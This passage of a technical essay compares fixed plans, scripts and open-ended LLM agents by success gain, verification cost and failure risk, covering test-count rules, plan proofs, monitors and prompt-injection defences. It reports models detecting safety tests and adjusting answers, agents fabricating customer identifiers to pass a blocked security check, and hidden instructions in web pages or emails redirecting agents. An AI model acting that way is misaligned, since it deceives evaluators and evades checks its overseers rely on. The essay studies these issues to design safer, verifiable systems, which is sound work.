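GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 recognized the change about equally often. Once GPT-5.5 recognized it, it nearly always succeeded, so the way to improve it further is to make changes easier to notice. Grok 4.20 failed most often at the diagnosis stage. Weaker models also tended to repeat the approach that had just failed. The judge was based on GPT-5.5 and may have favoured reasoning like its own, but the difference in final success doesn't depend on the judge.

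Extra reasoning helps some models. GPT-5.4-mini solved 42% of the changed tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 62% at its highest, but Kimi 2.6 did best at its medium setting. Training can also help. A small model trained only on ordinary tasks solved 11% of the changed ones. It solved 28–29% when half of its training tasks had been changed in similar ways, and 38% when it also had to label each action as, for example, inspecting, diagnosing or revising.

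### Changes that nobody announces

*CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that an unannounced change can do more harm than a larger announced one. In its travel-planning tasks, every tool has a price and the agent must find the cheapest sequence of tools. During a run, the software may announce that a tool is no longer available or that the traveller's preferences have changed. It may also change prices or remove tools without notifying the agent.

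They tested ten models. On five-step tasks without changes, GPT-5 chose the cheapest sequence 95.5% of the time. When prices changed, its score fell by about 20 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by almost 40. When the software banned a tool, both models lost only about 5 to 10 points, even though a ban altered the cheapest sequence more than a price change did. This suggests that much of the drop after price changes came from the models failing to notice them.

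Liu and colleagues report that scores fall by around 40% when conditions change. GPT-5 scored 35% in the hardest setting. However, this scoring counts a sequence that is slightly too expensive as a complete failure, so the financial loss could be much smaller.

Broken tools have a similar effect. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 327 retail tasks with a library of 1,665 tools. The agent has to search the library and chain at least five tool calls to find an answer. In the harder versions, broken or misleading tools replace some of the ones it needs, but at least one route to the answer always remains.

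When no tools were blocked, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 77%, and GPT-5.4 scored 52%. GPT-5.4's score fell to around 30% when only one route was left, and to 11% when that route was the longest. The 11% figure overstates the failure to adapt, because a longer route would be harder even for an agent that knew about it from the start.

Tools did the most damage when they failed silently, for example by returning "tuna" as the status of a refund. GPT-5.4 used such values in a later call 56% of the time, whereas no agent did this with an explicit error message. A designer can therefore help an agent notice problems without changing the model, by adding a few lines of code that reject any refund status not on a list of valid ones.

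### Knowing what is wrong and still failing

An agent may know exactly what is wrong with its plan and still not find a better one. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 307 household tasks, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit. Each task has about 40 hidden rules. For instance, there may be no iron in the house, or the user may be nervous about anything very hot. The agent proposes a plan, a simulated user names the rules it breaks, and the agent tries again. Because the user states the problem, the agent has little to notice or diagnose.

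GPT-5, the best of ten models, succeeded on 68% of the tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 35%. Gemini ended 91% of its runs with a plan that satisfied every rule, but the plan often wouldn't have accomplished the task.

Forgetting the rules explains only a small part of this. When the prompt repeated every rule revealed so far, success rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models tested. Telling models about other weaknesses in their plans raised success by about 10 points, but many of the revised plans broke rules that the earlier ones had met. Some of the failures may occur because 40 rules are hard to satisfy at once.

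In PlanBench-XL, agents also overlooked good alternatives they had already found. In failed runs on the unblocked tasks, 78% of unhelpful calls came after the agent had found a tool that would have brought it closer to the answer. Prompting agents to continue after a wrong answer improved most models' scores by less than 5 points.

GPT-5.4 gave up in 77% of its failed runs on these tasks, although it was told that every task had a solution. The older models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested made the opposite mistake, recognizing only 9% of impossible tasks as impossible. A rule for when to stop therefore needs testing on both solvable and impossible tasks.

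### Three runs that locate the problem

A designer can find out how much an agent loses in this way by running three systems on the same cases:

1. the fixed plan, with score *F*
2. the agent as it would really be used, with score *A*
3. the same agent with the hidden fact in its prompt, but no advice on how to respond, with score *D*

The cases should include changed and unchanged conditions in about the proportions expected in real use. Singh and colleagues compared unchanged, changed and disclosed versions of each task. Running the fixed plan as well shows whether the agent is worth having at all. If scores are success rates in percent, the three runs give:

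```
A − F      what the agent gains over the plan now
D − A      what it could still gain by finding out the fact
100 − D    what it loses even when it knows the fact
```

Suppose that in the running example the fixed plan succeeds 50% of the time, the agent 62%, and an agent that is told the cause 96%. The agent gains 12 points over the plan, and knowing the cause would add another 34. But the diagnostic test is only 90% accurate. An agent that always followed it would succeed about 86% of the time (0.9 × 96%), so better use of the test could add about 24 of those 34 points, and the other 10 would require a better test.

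Other results call for different responses:

| *F* | *A* | *D* | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 85 | 88 | Leave the agent's use of evidence alone, because it already gets nearly all of the benefit. |
| 50 | 40 | 88 | Have a script look up the fact and give it to the agent. |
| 50 | 52 | 55 | Find out whether the fact is useless or the agent can't act on it. |

In the second row, the agent does worse than the plan, although knowing the fact is very valuable. A designer who compared only *F* and *A* would reject adapting altogether, even though a workflow with one scripted look-up might succeed 88% of the time.

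For the last row, another run can give the agent the correct response as well as the fact. If the score then rises sharply, the agent knew what was wrong but couldn't revise its approach. If *D* is much higher than *A*, another run can include the raw evidence in the prompt, such as the relevant lines of a log. A score close to *D* then means the agent had failed to look at the evidence, and a score close to *A* means it can't interpret the evidence.

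*D* isn't a strict upper limit, because a better model might also act more effectively on the same fact. The method works only for facts the designer knows, usually from past incidents, so it can't measure how an agent would cope with something nobody anticipated.

### What longer tasks show

Agents use much of what they observe on long software tasks, since they could hardly finish one without reacting correctly to many error messages and failed tests. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November with new evidence from public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable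 Tasks* (2026), the original results showed time horizons doubling every four months. The update adds much longer tasks and shows that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

The scores above probably understate what current agents can do, because CostBench used models from 2025 and the strongest models in AdaPlanBench and PlanBench-XL have newer successors. The scores don't show by how much, and newer models don't always adapt better. GPT-5 did much better on AdaPlanBench than the more recent Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5's score fell by only 9 points when conditions changed on tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 22.5 on the tasks in the table. But in Tang and colleagues' planning tasks, the even newer GPT-6.1 Sol did far worse when it had to ask for missing facts than when it had them from the start.

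Succeeding on long tasks is also a different skill from coping with a broken assumption. GPT-5.4-mini solved slightly more of Singh and colleagues' unchanged tasks than Kimi 2.6 did, but its success rate on the changed tasks was 13 points lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its test tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and notes that agents did worse on messier tasks.

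Progress has also been slower where results are hard to check. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of them useful. Unlike an agent that can run automated tests on its code, an agent that designs an evaluation may not find out that it has gone wrong until someone tries to use the result.

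## Pricing the verification of each design

The comparisons so far leave out the work of verifying each design. How much work this takes depends mainly on how many different things the system might do and whether the designer can tell beforehand which are dangerous.

### Counting paths

With three possible results at each of ten steps, as in the earlier example, an agent has 59,049 possible paths. A plan that branches at only one of those steps has three. If all paths were equally likely, 1,000 test runs would cover less than 2% of the agent's paths, while twenty runs would almost certainly cover all three of the plan's.

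In practice, a few paths are common and the rest are rare. Suppose that each of ten steps gives the expected result 90% of the time and each of two surprises 5% of the time. Then 93% of runs follow one of the 201 paths with at most two surprises. The other 58,848 paths account for the remaining 7% of runs, and any particular path with three surprises occurs about once in 17,000 runs. Testing therefore soon covers the common paths but very few of the rare ones, where serious failures are probably more likely.

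The path count overstates the verification work if a simple rule generates the paths. In a script where each reaction depends only on the latest result, there are 30 reactions to check, three at each of ten steps. But a language model has the whole run so far in its prompt, so a file it read at step 2 may change what it does at step 9.

### Exact calculation with a hidden state

Calculating the chance of failure exactly, instead of sampling paths, is usually difficult because part of the state is hidden. For example, nobody knows at the start which fault the online shop has.

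Suppose there are *S* = 100 possible hidden states, and each action may change one into another with known probabilities. For a fixed plan, the calculation keeps a list of 100 probabilities and updates it once per step, which takes 100 × 100 multiplications. An adaptive policy may act differently after every history of observations, so each history needs its own list. With three possible observations per step, the work for *n* steps is roughly

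```
fixed plan                        n × S²
policy with M memory states       n × M × S²
policy that uses the full history (1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3^(n−1)) × S²
```

| Steps | Fixed plan | Policy with five memory states | Policy that uses the full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 295 million |
| 30 | 300,000 | 1.5 million | about 10¹⁸ |

A policy with a small memory, such as a script that tracks only which of five modes it is in, is nearly as easy to evaluate as a fixed plan.

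Results in complexity theory also suggest that fixed plans are easier to verify than adaptive policies. Deciding whether some fixed plan reaches a given expected value is in NP, so anyone who has such a plan can confirm quickly that it does. The same problem for adaptive policies is PSPACE-complete, which theorists believe puts it outside NP. A policy that reaches the value may be too large to write down or check.

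Simulation can easily estimate an average, however many paths the agent could take. With 400 independent runs, the margin of error on a success rate is at most about 5 percentage points. Estimating how often rare failures happen takes far more runs.

### The 3/p rule

Suppose a designer wants to show that a serious failure happens in fewer than a fraction *p* of runs. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

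```
(1 − p)^n  ≤  0.05
n  ≥  ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)  ≈  3 / p
```

The last step works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The number of paths doesn't appear in the formula, so the rule applies to an open-ended agent as well as to a script. But it limits only the overall failure rate. An agent could fail every time it takes a path that comes up once in 17,000 runs and still have an 84% chance of passing a 3,000-run test.

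A good system can also fail the test by chance. If its true failure rate is a third of *p*, it has only a 37% chance of completing 3/*p* runs without a failure. A designer can decide in advance to allow one failure, but the number of runs required then rises to about 4.7/*p*. Adding runs after a failure until the results look acceptable would invalidate the rule, for the same reason that repeated looks at a clinical trial's data produce false positives.

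If each test run costs *c* and people will use the system *N* times before it changes enough to need new tests, the price of testing per use is

```
3c / (p × N)
```

If each run costs $1, the target failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and the design is used 10,000 times, testing costs $3 per use. Changing models every few months raises that cost because it keeps the number of uses, *N*, small.

Testing a known danger deliberately takes far fewer runs than testing ordinary cases. Suppose the agent can do serious damage only when an order has no backup, which happens in 2% of real cases. If 300 tests without a backup produce no failure, the failure rate in such cases is below 1%, and the overall rate is below 0.02%. Showing this with ordinary cases would take 15,000 runs. The smaller number of tests is enough only if we know that the damage can't happen any other way, which is easier to establish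 for a plan that someone can read.

### When tests differ from real use

The 3/*p* rule assumes that the test cases resemble those the system will encounter. If backups were missing in only 0.1% of test cases but in 2% of real ones, a test could show a failure rate of at most 0.1% when the real rate was 2%.

Even the order of a list can change what an agent does. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, gave agents a list of customer orders or flight bookings and recorded which one they looked up first. With no plan in the prompt, reversing the list lowered the share of runs that started with a given record by 63 to 98 percentage points. When the prompt included a plan that named the record to read first, the agents followed it almost every time, in either list order. The plan made the agents more predictable but had no clear effect on how many retail and airline tasks they completed.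 In a larger set of tasks, repeated runs with the same plan still differed in up to 18% of cases.

The model may also detect the test. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer models can often detect tests and may then give the answers that evaluators expect. If a model behaved well whenever it detected a test, only the runs in which it failed to detect one would count as evidence. If it detected the test in 90% of runs, 300 clean runs would include only 30 useful ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 1% to 10%.

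Careless test design makes it easier for a model to recognize that it is being tested. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes file paths that contained the benchmark's name, and agents that went straight to websites with the answers. The researchers have since removed the name and blocked the sites. Realistic data and tool responses also make a test harder to recognize, but a designer can't easily prove that a model didn't notice it.

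A script runs the same commands in a test and in real use. If some of its steps are model calls, the text they produce may still differ, but the model can't add a step in response to signs that it is unmonitored.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Designers can learn more from a set of test runs than the number of failures. Rabanser and colleagues defined twelve measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

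| Dimension | Measure | How they calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of runs that succeed on a task, averaged over tasks |
| | Mix of actions | Similarity between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | Similarity between the sequences of actions in different runs |
| | Resources | How little cost and time vary between runs |
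| Robustness | Faults | Success when tools fail, divided by normal success |
| | Environment | Success when tool names and data formats change, divided by normal success |
| | Instructions | Success with reworded instructions, divided by normal success |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has higher stated confidence than a failure |
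| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no constraint |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity when it does break one |

The evaluation covered 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, with five runs of each. The robustness tests reworded the instructions, injected tool faults with 20% probability, and changed the format of the tools' data. Each agent was asked for its confidence after finishing, and a language model judged whether the agent had broken any constraints.

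Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded without any change in meaning. Calibration has improved in recent models, but discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its correct results from its wrong ones, hasn't improved consistently. A designer who wants to send only the doubtful cases to a human reviewer needs good discrimination. On Princeton's tracker, the most accurate agent has a discrimination score of 0.54, when guessing would give 0.5, so its confidence is almost no use for choosing which results to review.

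The slight improvement in overall reliability mentioned earlier came with a much larger rise in accuracy. Across the 15 agents on the tracker, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The newest models on the tracker are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the figures don't cover later ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol.

Part of the small range comes from how the measures work. Many older agents already scored close to 1 for coping with faults, which left little room to improve. An agent that always fails also counts as perfectly consistent, and the least accurate agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, more than most of the others. The first version of the study had the opposite problem, because its formula scored every task with mixed results as zero. Under the corrected formula, four successes in five runs score 0.36.

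A high average safety score can conceal violations. One agent on the tracker has a safety score of 0.97 but broke a constraint in about 6% of tasks, usually with moderate severity. The sample is also too small to rule out rare disasters. Five runs of each of the 26 customer-service tasks make 130 runs, so even a perfect record would only put an upper bound of about 2.3% on the violation rate, and repeated runs of the same task provide less evidence than runs of different tasks.

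In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that high-stakes autonomous work needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% for unpredictable failures to stop being a problem. By the 3/*p* rule, demonstrating this would take 3,000 to 300,000 runs without a failure. They expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the last, although agents would be fully reliable within three years if the current trend continued in a straight line. They also suggest letting agents explore different strategies during development but follow one consistent plan once deployed, which would make their deployed behaviour much easier to check.

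### Proving a plan before it runs

A proof can cover every path at once, including the rare ones that tests miss. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, built a system that checks an agent's plan before the agent uses any tools. It works as follows:

1. Once for each type of work, a language model translates the written policy into logical rules. It also describes what inputs each tool needs and what its results should satisfy. People then check and correct these. This took a few hours for each of three sets of tasks, which have 24, 33 and 41 rules.
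2. For each request, a language model writes a plan in a small programming language, with branches that depend on later tool results. It can reuse sub-plans for standard procedures such as refunds.
3. Dafny, a program that proves statements about code, checks the plan. If a check fails, the model receives an explanation and tries again, up to eight times.
4. The agent carries out the task with the plan as a guide. A monitor checks each tool call before it happens and blocks any call that would break a rule.
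5. After a block, the agent looks in the plan for another way to continue.

Dafny checks that every tool call has valid inputs, that the plan can't get stuck with no branch to follow, and that every complete path obeys all the rules. In one example, an airline allows cancellation only after a check that the passenger hasn't already flown part of the booking. A plan looks up the booking, calculates its age, and cancels it if it is no more than 24 hours old. Dafny rejects this plan because it never checks for flown flights before cancelling.

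Dafny doesn't try every possible age to find this out. At each point in the plan, it uses one logical formula to describe everything that could be true there, such as "the booking is at most 24 hours old". For a tool call, it then has to prove

```
(what could be true here)  and  (the condition for this branch)
        implies  (what the tool requires)
```

When branches rejoin, Soteria combines their formulas, so a single proof can cover thousands of paths. If the proof is still too hard for the software to complete, Soteria continues with a partly checked plan and relies on the monitor for the rest. Keeping plans small helps. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed when the model could use sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write a single plan.

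The proof is reliable only if the descriptions of the tools are accurate. If the tool that checks whether a flight has already flown uses yesterday's data, an approved plan can still cancel the wrong booking. The monitor stops the run when a result contradicts the tool's description, but it can't detect a result that is plausible but wrong. When a plan leaves a judgement to a language model, the proof assumes that the answer will meet a stated condition, which the software checks during the run. Plans also can't contain loops. This rules out an agent that keeps editing code until the tests pass, although a designer could write out a fixed number of attempts.

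He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. In the table, a success is a task that the agent completed without breaking any rule, and the middle column gives the best result from three other systems that block forbidden actions:

| Model and tasks | Success, no guard | Success, best other guard | Success, Soteria | Cost per task, no guard | Cost per task, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
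| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 52% | 56% | 88% | $0.32 | $0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 47% | 39% | 90% | $0.37 | $0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, files and documents | 12% | 9% | 19% | $0.97 | $0.43 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 34% | 50% | 60% | $0.03 | $0.13 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, retail | 20% | 19% | 35% | $0.04 | $0.15 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, files and documents | 2% | 2% | 12% | $0.05 | $0.03 |

Soteria was more expensive on the airline and retail tasks because it wrote a new plan after every message from the customer. Planning took a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per message, depending on the model, and occasionally about 8 seconds. The file and document tasks needed only one plan each, and on those Soteria was cheaper than the agent without a guard, probably because the plan prevented wasted steps.

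Soteria had no rule violations in any of these tests, as expected, because the monitor enforces the same rules that He and colleagues used to count violations. The result doesn't show that the rules captured the whole policy, and the researchers had to correct some rules and add missing ones while auditing the results.

The improvement in success is less certain for the smaller model. When He and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini five times on the airline tasks, with fewer attempts at planning, Soteria averaged 51% and the next-best guard 48%, with overlapping margins of error. The differences for Opus 4.6 on airline and retail tasks are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to luck.

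Checking the plans wasn't enough to keep the agents within the rules, because a model can depart from an approved plan. Without the monitor, GPT-5.4-mini obeyed every rule on 80% of airline tasks and Gemini 3 Flash on 58%. Adding the monitor raised both figures to 100%. Soteria also has a strict mode that blocks every call not in the plan. Strict mode makes the proof apply to what the agent actually does, but it also blocks harmless calls. If a customer who is cancelling one booking asks about another, the agent can't look it up unless the plan includes that step.

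### Enforcing rules during a run

An open-ended agent may have no complete plan to verify in advance, so a monitor has to check each action as it comes. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) surveyed 38 works on specifying and enforcing agents' safety requirements. It found that such monitors were the most mature way to enforce rules, but that their guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. For example, a monitor can block a file deletion if no backup was made first, but it can't guarantee that an agent will later restore a setting it has changed, because the agent hasn't yet chosen its later actions.

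Blocking an action can also leave the agent unable to finish its task. In one customer-service study in the survey, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, the agents often invented customer identifiers to get past the security check. Dantas and colleagues call this loss the "verifier tax". They give the finding their lowest certainty rating because it comes from one benchmark and two open-weight models.

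The loss seems to vary in He and colleagues' results. The other three guards all lowered Opus 4.6's success rate on retail tasks, from 47% to between 30% and 39%, but raised GPT-5.4-mini's on airline tasks from 34% to between 40% and 50%. Blocking probably does least harm when the agent has an obvious permitted alternative. Agent-C, a system in the survey, makes the model generate a permitted action in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 84% to 100% and task completion from 66% to 71%.

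Strict rules can reduce how much work gets done. Opus 4.6 completed 30% of the file and document tasks without a guard, if rule violations are ignored, compared with 19% under Soteria. Some of those rules concern procedure, such as reading a file back after writing it. A designer who makes every sensible habit a rule may lose completed tasks without preventing any serious failure.

The monitors themselves seem to add little delay, but the evidence is thin. Only one of the six systems that Dantas and colleagues compared had a reported overhead, a few milliseconds per rule, and no work in their survey measured the effect on total task time. A study by He and colleagues also found that checking took negligible time compared with model calls.

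Writing the right rules is harder. In one test in the survey, GPT-4o's translations of planning problems into a formal language were grammatically valid 96% of the time but had the right meaning only 25% of the time. Newer models should do better, but a person who understands the policy should still check every rule, because a monitor that enforces the wrong rule gives false confidence.

Other monitors use a second language model to review the agent's actions and written reasoning. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, several of the properties that make this review possible are weakening. Soteria's monitor checks only the tool calls, so it doesn't depend on whether the agent writes down its real reasons.

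### Settling the plan before reading untrusted text

The usual agent loop is vulnerable to instructions hidden in a web page, an email or a bug report, because the model reads this text just before it chooses its next action. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends a design called plan-then-execute, in which the model writes the whole plan before it reads any outside text. Hidden instructions then can't add a step to the plan or change the order of the steps.

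Attackers can still change the data that passes between steps. If the plan is to download a report, summarize it and email the summary to the chief executive, whoever controls the report can put a fraudulent link in the email. Del Rosario and colleagues therefore recommend giving each step access only to the tools it needs, so that the summarizing step can't send email. They also recommend having a separate model without tools read the outside text and return only specific facts, such as a date or an amount, and having a person approve irreversible actions.

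The protection depends on the program that carries out the plan. If each step is run by an open-ended agent, hidden text can redirect that agent during the step, and the agent can act on it with any tool it has. Replanning after reading outside text also weakens the protection, because the text can influence the new plan.

A plan with prewritten branches lies between a fixed plan and a fully adaptive policy. Suppose a script reads a bug report and chooses one of three repairs. An attacker who writes the report can choose which repair runs, but can't make the script do anything else. The designer should therefore make sure that even the most harmful repair would be tolerable when it isn't needed. How often past faults required each repair no longer matters, since the attacker will choose the most harmful one.

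The drawback of this protection is that the agent can't use what it reads to decide what to do next. Del Rosario and colleagues describe this loss of flexibility but don't measure it. The closest measurement comes from Li, Inan and colleagues, who tested chains of records and found that choosing all the reads in advance lowered the success rate by 5 to 16 percentage points. Their test had no attackers and fixed only what the model read, so a plan that also fixes the agent's other actions could lower the success rate more. On tasks where every case needs the same steps, such a plan might not lower it at all.

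### What each method can establish

| Method | Fixed plan | Few decision points, prewritten branches | Open-ended agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the paths | Covers the only sequence of steps | Covers every sequence, if there are a few dozen | Impractical |
| Failure-free test runs | Limit on the failure rate, for cases like those tested | The same, and a separate limit for each branch | Limit on the overall rate, but little about rare paths |
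| Reliability measures | How much the content of each step varies | Also how often a small change in the input switches the branch | How much the actions, their order and the cost vary |
| Proof before the run | Every step obeys the written rules, if the tools behave as described | The same for every branch, if there are no loops | Only possible if the agent writes a complete plan and the software holds it to that plan |
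| Run-time monitor | Catches violations that the proof missed | The same | Blocks calls that would break a written rule, without ensuring that the agent finishes |
| Plan settled before reading outside text | An attacker can change data but not actions | An attacker can also choose the branch | Not available, because the agent plans as it reads |

Suppose the online shop wants to verify that fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs overwrite a customer's order that has no backup. Each test costs $1.

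Testing alone would take about 30,000 clean runs and cost $30,000 for an open-ended agent with full access to the database, and the designer would have to repeat the tests for each new model. If 1% of orders lack a backup, 300 deliberate tests on such orders would cost only $300. But the agent could also lose orders in ways nobody thought to test, such as restoring an old copy of the whole database.

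Alternatively, the designer can remove the agent's direct access to the database and give it a single tool for changing orders. A monitor then allows a change to an order only after that order has been backed up successfully. Writing and reviewing this rule might take an afternoon, and it would still apply when the model changes. Only the backup tool, which is ordinary software, would still need testing. A script that makes the corrections itself would need the same tests, plus a few minutes for someone to read its branches.

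For this failure, the monitored agent therefore takes only slightly more work to verify than the script. The agent can still freely read the code and write a repair, as long as it works on a separate copy and has no other way to reach the orders.

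## Comparing the gain with the cost and deciding

A designer who has estimates of the gain, the verification cost and the risk can compare two designs with a few lines of arithmetic. The rate of serious failures is usually the hardest part to estimate, so it helps to work out first how high that rate could be without changing which design is better.

### The break-even formula

Take two designs for the same task, a simpler one and a more adaptive one, and let

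```
N = uses per year
g = net gain per use from the more adaptive design, leaving out serious failures
V = extra verification cost per year
r = extra rate of serious failures, per use
L = loss per serious failure
```

The more adaptive design is the better choice if

```
N × (g − r × L)  >  V
```

If *r* is higher than *g*/*L*, the adaptive design loses money on average with each use, so using it more increases the total loss. If *r* is lower, the design recovers its verification cost after *V*/(*g* − *rL*) uses.

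*V* is the cost of one round of testing divided by the number of years for which its evidence stays valid. If the team retests for a new model every four months, *V* is three times the cost of a round.

### Three designs for the broken service

The running example now has three candidate designs. All the figures are invented.

| Design | Success rate | Running cost | Net value per use |
|---|---|---|---|
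| Fixed plan: always repair A | 50% | 0 | 50 |
| Script: run one test, then make the matching repair | 90% | 5 | 85 |
| Open-ended agent | 97% | 8 | 89 |

The agent succeeds more often than the script because it can look for more evidence when a test result seems doubtful. Suppose a serious failure is a repair that destroys customer data, at a loss of 20,000. Each test run costs 20 because someone has to set up a copy of the service and check it for damage afterwards.

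| | Script instead of fixed plan | Agent instead of script |
|---|---|---|
| Net gain per use | 35 | 4 |
| Highest acceptable extra rate of serious failures | 0.175% | 0.02% |
| Failure-free test runs needed to show this | about 1,710 | about 15,000 |
| Cost of those runs | about 34,000 | about 300,000 |
| Uses needed to repay it, if no serious failure occurs | about 980 | about 75,000 |

The number of runs comes from the 3/*p* rule. The runs give an upper bound on a design's total failure rate, and the same bound applies to its extra failure rate over a simpler design, since the extra rate can't be higher than the total.

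With 1,000 faults a year, the script makes up for its testing within a year, while the agent takes 75 years. With a million, the agent takes about four weeks.

These repayment times are optimistic. After 15,000 clean runs, the agent's true failure rate could still be close to 0.02%, and at that rate it gains nothing over the script. A single loss of data would cancel the gain from 5,000 uses of the agent, or from about 570 uses of the script. A more cautious designer could double the test runs, which would halve the highest plausible failure rate, so at least half of the gain would remain. But the testing would cost twice as much and the guaranteed gain per use would be half as large, so repayment would take four times as many uses, or about 3,900 for the script and 300,000 for the agent.

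### Comparing each design with the next simpler one

If the designer compares the agent directly with the fixed plan, the gain is 39 per use. The acceptable failure rate is then 0.195%, and about 1,540 test runs are enough, which the agent's gain offsets after about 790 uses. But 35 of the 39 comes from running the test and following its result, which the script also does, so this comparison misleadingly makes the agent look even easier to justify than the script.

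If the agent destroys data in 0.1% of uses and the other two designs never do, the agent nets 69 on average, 19 more than the fixed plan but 16 less than the script. A designer who never considered the script would choose the agent and give up an average of 16 per use.

Each step towards more freedom therefore needs its own comparison, and the later steps often have small gains. If testing is the only way to verify a design and each test run costs *c*, the requirements are roughly

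```
test runs       3 × L / g
cost of tests   3 × c × L / g
uses to repay   3 × c × L / g²
```

The gain is squared in the last line because a smaller gain both raises the cost of the tests and increases the number of uses needed to recover that cost. The script's gain is about 9 times the agent's, so the agent needs about 77 times as many uses.

A small gain is also hard to measure. Suppose 9% of cases are solved only by the agent and 2% only by the script. With 200 cases, the margin of error on this 7-point difference is about 4.5 points. Since each point is worth 1, the uncertainty is larger than the agent's whole net gain of 4. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 4,000 cases.

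### Stakes, volume and model quality

The number of uses needed rises in proportion to the loss from a serious failure:

| Loss per serious failure | Uses to repay testing, script instead of plan | Uses to repay testing, agent instead of script |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 750 |
| 20,000 | 980 | 75,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 98,000 | 7.5 million |

Reducing the loss may therefore do more to justify using the agent than improving the agent would. If reliable backups cut the loss from 20,000 to 200, a team with 1,000 faults a year would recover the cost of testing the agent in nine months. Cheaper verification has a similar effect. If a monitor that costs 2,000 to write and check could block every command that destroys data, the team would recover that cost after using the agent 500 times.

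A better model can also change the answer. If the agent's success rate rose to 99% and its running cost fell to 3, its net value would be 96. Its gain over the script would rise from 4 to 11, and it would recover the cost of its testing after about 9,900 uses instead of 75,000. But if its success rate fell below 93% at the original running cost, it would be worth less than the script even if it never destroyed any data.

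Better models can help only so much here, because no design can net more than 100. Even a perfect agent that cost nothing to run would gain only 15 over the script, and would need about 5,300 uses to recover the cost of its testing. A team with 1,000 faults a year that changes its model every year can therefore rule out any agent that needs this kind of testing, without building one. The team could still reduce the loss or find a cheaper way to verify the agent.

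Model quality matters most in long tasks. *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) models a chain of steps that fail independently, so the chain's reliability is the product of its steps' reliabilities. A chain of ten steps works 74% of the time if each step is 97% reliable, and 90% of the time if each is 99% reliable. A real agent may do better than this if it notices and corrects its mistakes. A better model also improves a fixed chain of model calls, so the designer has to measure both the agent and the fixed chain again.

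The simpler design may also have room for improvement without a new model. In Yang and Zhu's model, extra output tokens have diminishing returns at every step, and the best way to divide a fixed budget is to give more tokens to the steps that improve slowly. If a workflow gives every step the same budget, redividing it this way may be cheaper than replacing the workflow with an agent.

### When nobody can estimate the failure rate

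Sometimes there is no reasonable estimate of *r*. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) describes a company in a safety-regulated field that built an experimental group of agents to assess the risks of malfunctions. To use them in safety work, the company needed documented limits on how the agents could behave, but had no way to establish those limits. The experiment did not become part of normal production.

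A designer in this position can still calculate *g*/*L*, the highest acceptable rate, and ask whether any evidence they could realistically gather could show that the true rate is lower. If not, the simpler design is the sensible default, but the designer can avoid depending on the estimate in two ways.

One option is to limit the loss so that the failure rate hardly matters. If the agent works on a disposable copy and the worst outcome is a wasted run, a loss of 3, then a gain of 4 per use would exceed the loss even if every run failed. In general, *r* doesn't affect the decision once *L* is smaller than *g*, because each use can fail at most once. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes several teams that limit losses this way. One team's agent investigates outages and writes reports for engineers, but can't change the live system.

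The other is to have a person approve each irreversible action. A review that costs 3 would reduce a gain of 4 to 1. But these supervised uses also provide evidence, because the reviewer can record what the agent would have done without approval. This evidence is better than ordinary tests in one respect, because the cases are real. At 1,000 faults a year, collecting 1,710 supervised uses would take less than two years, and collecting 15,000 would take 15. The method also depends on the reviewer recognizing dangerous actions, and people who have approved hundreds of harmless ones may stop looking carefully.

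### What deployed teams choose

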